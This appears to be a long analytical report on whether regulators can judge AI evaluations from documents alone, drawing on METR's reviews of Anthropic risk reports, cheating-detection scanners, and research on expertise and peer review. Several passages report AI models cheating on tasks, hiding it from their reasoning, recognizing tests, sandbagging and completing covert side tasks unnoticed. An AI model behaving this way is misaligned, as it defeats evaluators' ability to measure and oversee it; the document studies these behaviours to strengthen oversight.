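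Evaluators can accidentally reveal to a model that it is being tested. In AgentHarm, which tests whether models carry out harmful requests, error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". Dubois and colleagues say that researchers only discovered this later. Anyone who read the error messages closely could have noticed the path, even without running the test, but a report of the scores would not have included it.

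Evaluators can also search a model's reasoning for words such as "test", "scenario" or "roleplay", but this works only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. UK AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and they may also recognize tests without mentioning it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment and worried that later models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to avoid detection. UK AISI's exercise with sandbagging models suggested that experience with testing may not help much here.

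### Searching transcripts with AI

Most of these investigations relied on scanners, which are programs or AI models that search transcripts for a particular pattern. Evaluators first read some transcripts themselves, as they did when searching for refusals, to decide what a scanner should look for. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with surprising transcripts, such as successes that took very few steps, or attempts by a model that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

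Some scanners start doing the task in the transcript instead of judging the transcript, and some report things that are not there, so Dubois and colleagues recommend making them cite the relevant lines. CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, because its staff could discard false alarms but would never see the cases the reviewers missed. It found that the reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solutions.

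False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose 3 of 1,000 transcripts contain a successful cheat, and a scanner finds all 3 but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It will flag about 23 transcripts, about 20 of them wrongly. People therefore need to check the flagged transcripts before anyone changes a score.

Evaluators who check a scanner against human labels need to include transcripts that it did not flag, or they will not learn what it missed. They also have to repeat the check whenever they change the model behind the scanner. UK AISI tested its scanner on cases of cheating that staff had found by hand. Evaluators can also use tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, as in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), so that every pass is a known case of cheating.

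A scanner can still miss many suspicious runs. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), researchers checked whether AI agents had cheated while writing programs to solve logic problems. One scan of the transcripts and another of the finished programs each flagged four runs, but they had only one run in common, so either scan alone would have missed three of the seven.

People who have never run an evaluation could do much of this work if they had the transcripts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 recorded failures without running any agent again. It classified each by whether the agent, the grader or the task was at fault, with a separate category for transcripts that had too little evidence to decide.

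Transcripts reveal a loophole only if a model tried to use it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) notes, for example, that a scanner can catch an agent listing every possible answer and then show whether the grader gives credit for it. If no agent has tried this, someone has to find the weakness by examining the grader itself, as Zhu and colleagues did with their checklist.

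## What reviewers can find by reading a report without testing

A regulator that relies on document review may get no transcripts, only the developer's papers and answers to questions. METR has worked in much this way since 2025, reviewing the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its Claude models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR grades its objections by severity and tries to note where unpublished evidence influenced its judgment, so its reviews are an unusually detailed record of what people can find by reading.

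### The May 2026 review

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic considered the danger of a model that could automate research and development, which might greatly speed up progress in AI or in fields such as biological weapons. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models was very low, because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most tests of this ability were no longer informative because models scored near the top, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

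For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied an internal review of its argument, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research, the survey questions, and summaries of how it had followed up with respondents. METR also used material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was one in a thousand. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1 percent, or letting staff write in any figure.

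Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic sent direct messages to these five, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Because Anthropic followed up only on the high answers, the messages were also much more likely to lower the result than to raise it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

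The survey's wording may have had a similar effect. In the introduction, Anthropic told staff that it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR also found two gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for every other field, but gave no reason why models would automate AI research first. METR thought they probably would, but did not investigate this closely because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also considered only full automation. AI progress could still speed up enormously if models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction.

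METR found the evidence in the report inadequate and would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone. Yet it agreed that the risk was very low. By then it had results from its own evaluations, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

### What it took to find the flaws

| Flaw | Where the evidence was | What a reviewer needed to know |
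|---|---|---|
| Only 16 people answered | Published report | Basic statistics |
| Anthropic followed up only the high answers | Published account of the survey, with details in private correspondence | Survey methods |
| Lowest answer covered anything under 50 percent | Survey questions, shared privately | Survey methods |
| Wording invited low answers | Survey questions, shared privately | Survey methods |
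| Missing answer counted as negative | Private correspondence | How to check a summary against the records |
| No argument that AI research comes first | Published report | How to follow an argument |
| Partial automation ignored | Published report | How AI research is done |
| Staff may misjudge what AI can do for them | Published report and METR's earlier research | Results of that research |

Anyone trained in statistics or survey design could have found the first five of these flaws with the same papers. The last is closer to a judgment from experience. METR had run randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity and learned from them that people estimate such effects badly. It especially doubted that staff could guess how much more a model they had hardly used could do with better elicitation. The trial results are public, so a well-read official could have raised the same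 doubt, but someone who had run the trials was more likely to think of it.

The review is therefore evidence against the claim that judgment comes only from running evaluations, but weak evidence, because METR's staff run evaluations for a living. That experience may be why they looked hard at the survey. Nobody gave the same papers to statisticians who had never tested a model, and what METR missed is unknown.

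METR made one of these mistakes itself, despite its experience. It had already discussed the same survey in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March. There it criticized Anthropic for overstating the result, but wrote that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. METR learned that one of them had not when Anthropic later shared more about the follow-up. It needed the records to discover this, and more years of testing would not have helped.

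### Where the confidence came from

The evidence that reassured METR in May came from outside Anthropic's report. Part of it was the model's record in public use, which anyone can follow without having run a test. In March, too, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But this kind of evidence is available only after release, so it cannot help an official decide whether to allow the release.

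The rest came from testing, including METR's estimates of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete. METR had not made these estimates for the review, and the official could have read them on its website. The case is therefore good evidence that someone independent needs to test models, but weaker evidence that the person who judges the report must do the testing. An official who relied on METR's estimates would still have to decide whether METR's tests were any good, which was easier for METR's staff because they knew how they had run them.

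Testing gave METR reasons for doubt as well as confidence. The March review covered the risk of sabotage, in which a model might act on its own in ways that help cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued partly from an alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations meant to reveal whether a model has dangerous goals of its own. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the earlier Opus 4.5. The comparison was rough because METR had used different infrastructure and methods of detecting cheating. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 percent of attempts. Together with examples from Anthropic and other outside researchers, the cheating made METR suspect that the assessment had missed other bad behavior, some of it perhaps worse. A reader with only Anthropic's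 report would have had fewer grounds for that suspicion.

Testing also becomes less reassuring as models improve. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do without more and harder tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

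### When unpublished material changed the verdict

During the March review, METR dropped several objections after private correspondence. For example, Anthropic had left out the score on one test, writing that the test drew out too little of the model's ability for the result to be worth much. METR asked for the score, learned that it was low, and withdrew the objection. METR also had a serious objection about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power, which it downgraded to minor after seeing more results from an automated scan of the tasks. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

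Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In another private message, it then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. The official, reading only the published report, would have had no reason to change her mind about either.

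In October 2026, unpublished material made METR's staff more worried. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of a report that Anthropic had written in August. This is about as close as METR has come to pure document review. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

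METR had much more access when it reviewed another section of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Seeing that "not yet by a factor of 2"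 was a poor description of 1.97 required access to the private version but no expertise.

The public still cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outside readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Even with access, METR could not settle everything, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

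The unpublished material mostly removed objections in March but gave reasons for concern in October and November. An official who sees only public reports therefore cannot correct for the missing material by always being a little more or less suspicious.

### What reports leave out

Academic papers on AI models also omit a lot. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database for papers about language models from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574 that evaluated a model. Only 18.4 percent of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the evaluation. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often turn this on or off. Among those that tested such models, 21.2 percent of full papers and only 2.2 percent of abstracts disclosed the setting used. Yet about half of the abstracts they audited drew conclusions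 about "AI" in general rather than the particular models tested.

A missing date matters because models improve quickly. Gringras and Salahshoor compared each tested model with the best one available at the time, using an index of general capability from Epoch AI. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, somewhat more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose better models, or Gringras and Salahshoor may have exaggerated the gap for other papers because they had to estimate the dates.

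Small undisclosed weaknesses in a setup can also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example with nine settings, such as the tools and the prompt, each of which limits a model to 95 percent of what it could otherwise do. If the effects multiply, the test shows only 63 percent of the model's ability, or 39 percent if each setting limits it to 90 percent. Real settings interact and can make up for one another, so the example is only a rough guide.

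The audit covered academic papers, mostly about applied fields such as medicine and law, so its rates may not apply to developers' risk reports. It also did not repeat any evaluations, so it cannot show how often the missing details would have changed a result.

Developers deliberately leave some information out of their reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors, while other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Even reasonable omissions can matter. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) approved of Anthropic's redactions but found that some of them affected METR's judgment. Those redactions covered how much more computing power had gone into training Claude Opus 4 than an earlier model, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus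 4.1.

Other details go unreported because nobody thinks they are worth mentioning. The reasoning setting in an academic paper is probably one of these. Anthropic asked survey respondents about "modest" improvements to the scaffold but left the word out of its report, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. Readers usually cannot tell whether such an omission was careless or deliberate.

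Developers also cannot report what they do not know. CAISI, for instance, did not know that models had cheated on its tests until it searched the old transcripts. These three reasons for leaving things out roughly match the concealed knowledge, mismatched salience and unrecognized knowledge that Collins found among physicists.

### Whether better reports would close the gap

One reply to the case for hands-on testing is that officials would judge well enough if developers wrote better reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a detailed attempt to define such a report. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and drew up requirements under six headings:

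- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test is about, what results would show that the model does or doesn't have the dangerous ability, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Test construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, how the developer wrote and checked the scoring guide, who or what did the grading, and whether graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used.
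- **Model performance:** typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how well people did on the same test and how the developer recruited them, or a different comparison and the reason for choosing it.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, predictions for the near future, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

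Such a report would help the official judge the model that found four flags out of forty. She would know whether safeguards had been active, and so how seriously to consider refusals as an explanation for the score. If the developer had tried several scaffolds, she could see whether the score changed between them.

The standard applies to chemical and biological tests, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's staff survey. But similar rules would have exposed some of the survey's faults by requiring Anthropic to state what result would have changed its mind and to describe any notable disagreement among its staff. The missing answer could still have gone unnoticed, because Anthropic would have met a requirement to state its result even though the result it stated was wrong.

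McCaslin and colleagues assess the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a bad test. They explain how to score a report against the standard and include a graded example, but the example is stylized and doesn't show how well real reports do. Where publishing a detail would be dangerous, they recommend that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The body still needs someone who can judge what the developer has given it.

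*Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would also have developers give the reasons behind the test. For any existing model, developers would defend three assumptions: that they have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the stand-in tasks can't do the dangerous ones either, and that the evaluators have drawn out what the model can do. The paper lists seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models, including that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop.

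Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the three assumptions when the worry is misuse by people. Evaluators could, for example, train the model further and remove safeguards that ordinary users cannot remove. It is much less clear how to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, because it might find a route to harm that bypasses the stand-in tasks, or underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart propose that outside experts review the justifications, and that developers halt development if the reviewers find them inadequate.

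Writing down an assumption gives a reader something definite to question. METR had to notice for itself that Anthropic had not defended treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. Under this proposal, the missing defense would have been obvious. METR tried something similar in its 2025 review. It had Anthropic fill in a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected to rely on most, then asked follow-up questions, such as how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors. By the end of the process, the number of significant issues in METR's review had fallen from six to three.

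But the proposal also leaves the hardest judgment to the reviewers. If a developer justifies its elicitation by listing twelve prompting techniques and three scaffolds, reviewers have to know whether that was a serious effort. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to verify such claims about the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not make standardized claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish the evidence, because standards cannot develop while everyone depends on private judgment. This is a reason to write better reports even if today's readers cannot fully judge them.

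### What a complete report would still hide

Even if an honest developer met every requirement of *STREAM (ChemBio)* and defended every assumption, its report would describe the setup it meant to use. Reviewers reading the report would therefore not see faults the developer had not noticed, such as cut-off instructions or a grader that accepted a shortcut.

The official also could not tell how much a better setup would have added. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR noticed that the company reported no results for very expensive scaffolds, such as one that makes a thousand attempts and takes a vote. It thought Opus 4 might reliably complete many hour-long software tasks that way, though at a cost that made this impractical for sabotage. METR found the gap by reading, probably helped by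 its experience of building such tasks, but measuring how much the scaffold would have helped required running it.

Reviewers also cannot determine from a report whether the model recognized that it was being tested. In March, METR suspected that Opus 4.6 could tell that some of Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial. Full descriptions of every scenario would not have removed that doubt. METR recommended that Anthropic investigate how often the model recognized tests and whether this changed its behavior, which would require new experiments.

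Simple factual errors can also go unnoticed, as the miscounted survey answer did. A regulator could catch many of them by asking for the raw records along with the report.

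## Whether people can judge work they do not do themselves

METR's reviews cannot show whether someone who had never run an evaluation could have found the same flaws. Harry Collins makes the best argument that such a person could, though his laser study is also some of the best evidence for the opposite view.

### Doing the work and speaking its language

Collins and Robert Evans divide specialist skill into two kinds. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, while interactional expertise is command of its language and reasoning, gained through long conversation with practitioners rather than by doing the work. Collins is their main example. He spent about a decade among physicists who study gravitational waves, and by the end he could argue with them about their detectors, though he could not do their calculations or help build the apparatus.

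In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), Collins and Evans accept that nobody can learn to do a job by talking about it. But they think talk can give people an understanding of the job that is as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments. They point out that scientists who review papers or grant applications, and managers of technical projects, often judge work they could not do themselves. If Collins and Evans are right, the claim that judgment comes only from running evaluations is false.

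The idea grew out of a dispute about whether computers need bodies to be intelligent. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought they did. The AI researcher Doug Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described as almost totally disabled from birth but entirely fluent in speech. Collins concluded that a society needs people who sit on chairs before it can develop a way of talking about chairs, but that one member can learn to talk about them without ever sitting on one. Similarly, some people have to run AI evaluations, but perhaps not everyone who judges evaluations needs to have run one.

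Collins and Evans's boldest claim is that someone with only interactional expertise could, in principle, become so fluent that no language-only test could distinguish them from a practitioner. They call this a conjecture that may be wrong, and say they did not really believe it when they began testing it. *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014) finds inconsistencies and unnecessary vagueness in how Collins and Evans use their terms. In 2002, for example, they defined interactional expertise as enough to "interact interestingly" with specialists and carry out a sociological study of them. An official could meet that definition and still be unable to tell a sound report from a misleading one.

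The objection is less helpful to a regulator whose staff only read reports. Collins and Evans think a field's spoken language carries tacit knowledge, which people absorb by taking part in the conversation. Collins warns that a clear written account of a science can leave readers feeling that they understand it when they do not. He and Evans also expect a person's grasp of the language to become outdated if they lose touch with practitioners. Under their theory, an official could therefore learn to judge evaluations without running them, provided she spends years talking with people who do.

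### The imitation game

Collins and Evans adapted a parlor game to test for interactional expertise. A judge sends written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to a certain group and one who pretends to. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the pretender has mastered the group's way of talking.

In one of the first imitation game experiments, color-blind people pretended to have normal color vision, and the judges could not pick them out, according to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). One explanation is that color-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about color. Later games with blind people supported this. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) reports that blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind, presumably because few sighted people spend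 much time listening to blind people. Judy Kim and colleagues also compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people and found that the blind participants had gained a rich understanding of color through language alone, as Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*.

Collins then played the game himself, as described in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016). A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist from the field answered by email. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which answers were his, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

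The test conditions favored Collins. The organizers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of personal style. Nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised his doctorate. Collins and Evans accept that most people who study a scientific field could not pass such a test, because few can spend as long in the field as Collins did.

### From answering questions to finding errors

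Passing the game requires answering other people's questions, but an official reading a report has to notice that something is wrong without being asked. The color-blind participants could talk about color like anyone else, but they would still not see that a wire was red when the diagram called for green.

Collins's second game, in 2015, came closer to the official's task because people also marked the answers. A physicist at Cardiff set eight new questions, such as whether ten times the laser power would make a detector more sensitive. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. The markers saw the 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so each person could score at most 32.

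| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists in the department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

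The social scientists with no background in the subject gave everyone about the same mark, because good and bad answers looked much alike to them. Collins's marks separated the specialists from the outsiders, as the specialists' own marks did, so his years of conversation had taught him to recognize good answers as well as give them.

The other physicists in the department did surprisingly badly. Even the specialists gave them only slightly higher marks than the social scientists. The physicist who did best had learned about the field from seminars, popular articles and papers read while serving on review and policy committees. A regulator's technical staff would often have a similar background, with good general training and occasional contact with the subject. But each group had only two or three members, and Collins designed the exercise, took part in it and marked it.

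Collins also made a mistake that a document reviewer could easily make. One question asked which disturbances a detector would avoid by being underground. He thought the main one was the changing gravitational pull of air moving in the wind, and that the physicists had got it wrong. He learned only after many inquiries that his answer was ten years out of date. Physicists had since found that this effect was small and that ripples in the ground caused by seismic noise mattered more. An official who learned two years ago what a generous token budget was could make a similar mistake.

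He felt more keenly the loss of no longer knowing many of the people, because specialists judge a claim partly by who makes it. When the first gravitational wave was detected in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from the first two days of discussion. They came from 45 people. He knew roughly 20 of them, and thought he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He could catch up on a technical point with a phone call, but getting to know a community's competence and biases takes years.

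The best evidence that a person like Collins can find a hidden weakness is an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build detectors four kilometers long. Barish said that a 40-meter prototype had already reduced noise to the level the large detectors needed, so their extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need to get enough light. It had not. Barish agreed that power recycling could add noise that the prototype's results did not show, though he regarded this as a matter of hard work, not a fundamental obstacle.

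Collins had found an untested step in an expert's argument without being able to build or calculate anything. An official could ask a developer a similar question, such as whether it had tested the model with the tools customers would have. But Collins was drawing on the arguments of a discontented LIGO scientist, and Barish's concession does not show that the project should have waited. Collins was less successful when he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself. He got into another heated argument with the physicists, and now calls the attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided".

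Arsal and colleagues tested judges under conditions even closer to document review. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once pretending to be in the other group. Judges then read or listened to the descriptions one at a time, without being able to ask questions, and decided which were genuine. The judges included 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who rarely met blind people, and 39 sighted mobility specialists, who had master's degrees and an average of 13 years' experience.

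The researchers measured how well each group could separate genuine descriptions by blind people from imitations. Assuming no leaning toward either answer, the results are equivalent to about 68 percent correct for blind judges, 63 percent for the specialists and 59 percent for other sighted people. Blind judges were clearly better than ordinary sighted ones, but the specialists' lead over ordinary sighted judges could be chance. Even the 68 percent may be partly due to an accidental clue, since the genuine descriptions were nearly twice as long as the fake ones. The experiment therefore gives some support to learning from experience, but only weak support to the idea that years of close professional contact can replace it.

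### Basketball players and people who watch basketball

A study of basketball gives stronger evidence that doing a task helps people judge it. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed short films of free throws to ten Italian professional players, ten "expert watchers" (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. The researchers stopped each film at one of ten points, from early in the throw until the ball was almost at the basket. For each of 120 clips, participants said whether the ball would go in, or that they did not know.

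| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct when they gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The coaches and journalists watched about as much basketball each week as the players did, and had been involved with the sport for an average of 17 years. Yet they were hardly more accurate than students who had never played. The players' advantage was greatest before the ball left the thrower's hands, which suggests that the players could read the thrower's body movements while the others had to wait and follow the ball.

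The coaches had been players too, and had stopped about nine years earlier on average, so the comparison is not quite between people who play and people who never have. Playing may have given the coaches the skill, which then faded, or perhaps only professionals had ever had it. The watchers were also older, and clubs may choose professionals partly because they are good at reading an opponent's movements.

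Predicting a throw from the angle of a little finger is a bodily skill, unlike reading transcripts. A test of whether people who cannot program can find faults in a program would be a closer parallel. But the basketball study should still worry a regulator, because the coaches and journalists were more willing than the novices to commit to an answer and were wrong more often when they did, though the difference in wrong answers just missed statistical significance. Long familiarity with the game seems to have given them the confidence to answer but not much of the ability to answer correctly.

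### Researchers who review other people's research

Scientific journals ask researchers with plenty of hands-on experience to judge reports of work similar to their own, usually from the manuscript alone. To find out how well they do it, several research teams have planted errors in papers and counted how many the reviewers found.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) sent a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses to 420 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two weaknesses. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a 2024 survey of research on the subject, no reviewer found more than five. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports did not change how many weaknesses the reviewers found.

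*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) tested a larger group, 607 *BMJ* reviewers, on three papers that each had nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about two-thirds or more each time. They most often noticed the biased assignment of patients to treatments. Over 60 percent of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the other reviewers.

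These flaws were detectable from the text. Many faults in AI evaluations do not show up in the report, so reviewers of AI reports might do even worse. The studies show that experience of doing research does not make people reliable at finding errors by reading. Experience may still help, since neither study included reviewers who had never done research, and they might have found even fewer errors.

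Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 reviewers for a leading journal of emergency medicine and compared their backgrounds with the scores that editors had given 2,856 of their reviews. About 62 percent had led a grant-funded research project, but this made no significant difference to the quality of their reviews. Neither did academic rank or formal training in assessing research. Reviewers at university hospitals did somewhat better, but even a model combining every factor could pick the better of two reviews only about 52 or 53 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing.

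This counts against the view that people who have done more of the work will judge it better. But the evidence is limited, because the journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly scored badly, and nearly all of those left probably had some research experience. The editors also rated each review as a whole rather than checking it against a list of known errors.

Short courses have done little to help. An earlier report on the *BMJ* trial, summarized by ASAPbio, found that reviewers who had taken a face-to-face course or used a self-taught package caught significantly more major errors than untrained ones, but the benefit was gone six months later. The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Every test paper was flawed, so the trial could not show whether they had become better at telling good papers from bad ones or just more critical. *Impact of interventions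 to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied considerably between trials. Some of those reviewers had received feedback, but it was the editor's rating of their review, which does not show a reviewer which errors she missed.

### Forecasts and worked examples

People seem better at judging whether a result will hold up than at saying what is wrong with it. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 published experiments and got a significant result in the same direction as the original for 13. Other researchers, who did not run the replications, had forecast the outcomes beforehand through bets and a survey. Their forecasts correlated strongly with the results.

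Those forecasters were researchers. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave a similar task to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology. One group read short descriptions of 27 studies and predicted the replication result correctly 59 percent of the time. A second group, who also learned how strong the original statistical evidence was, predicted correctly 67 percent of the time.

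People with no experience of the work can do better than chance from a paragraph of text, and a simple piece of extra information helps them. But misjudging a third of reports would be too high an error rate for an official who has to rely on them. Forecasters can also succeed just by doubting surprising claims. An official could likewise doubt a score far below those of comparable models, but she would not know whether the token budget or the grader had caused it.

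Research on teaching bears on how a novice might get better. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, Sweller and Cooper (1985) had some students solve a series of algebra problems, while others alternated between studying a worked solution and solving a problem of the same type. The students with worked solutions got through the material faster, and then solved similar test problems faster and with fewer errors, a result later researchers call the worked-example effect. Sweller and Cooper's explanation was that searching for a solution leaves beginners with little attention for learning the pattern.

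For AI evaluations, a worked example might be a transcript in which an experienced evaluator has marked where a tool failed and explained how she knew the tool was at fault and not the model. A beginner who runs her own evaluation may spend most of a day installing software and see only one such failure. In the same time she could study dozens of marked transcripts.

The comparison has limits. Students who had studied worked solutions had no advantage on unfamiliar kinds of problems, and new models often fail in unfamiliar ways. Algebra also has settled rules that a teacher can write out in full. The students with worked solutions still solved half the problems themselves, so the experiment supports mixing examples with practice more than it supports reading alone.

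### When experience produces reliable intuition

Experience makes some people very good judges but only makes others confident. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgment, and Klein for studying how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can trust skilled intuition when two conditions hold. The situation must be regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. They contrasted anesthesiologists, who soon see how a patient responds, with radiologists, who may get little information about whether their diagnoses were right. They also warned that confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to its accuracy.

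Running evaluations gives consistent cues and quick feedback about some faults. Missing software, for example, produces much the same error messages from one model to the next, and a rerun soon shows whether installing it helped. After a few hundred such cases, an evaluator can probably trust her feeling that a broken tool caused a failed attempt.

An evaluator's feeling that a model can do no better deserves much less trust, because no score can confirm it. The patterns also change from model to model, as Starace found with scaffolds. Evaluators get even less feedback on faults in grading, since those who never check the attempts marked successful will not learn that some were false.

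The same evaluator may therefore be a good judge of broken tools and a poor judge of whether the elicitation was good enough. Kahneman and Klein thought that many professionals have uneven skill like this and often do not know where it ends. An official who hires an experienced evaluator and asks for an opinion on everything in a report may not know where the evaluator's skill ends either.

It is harder to say whether practice without feedback makes people overconfident. American weapons designers recalled that their trust in their calculations grew during the testing pause that began in 1958. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that journal reviewers get worse over time, and most rarely learn what they missed. But worse reviews don't show that reviewers have become more confident, and reviewers may simply put in less effort as they get older and busier.

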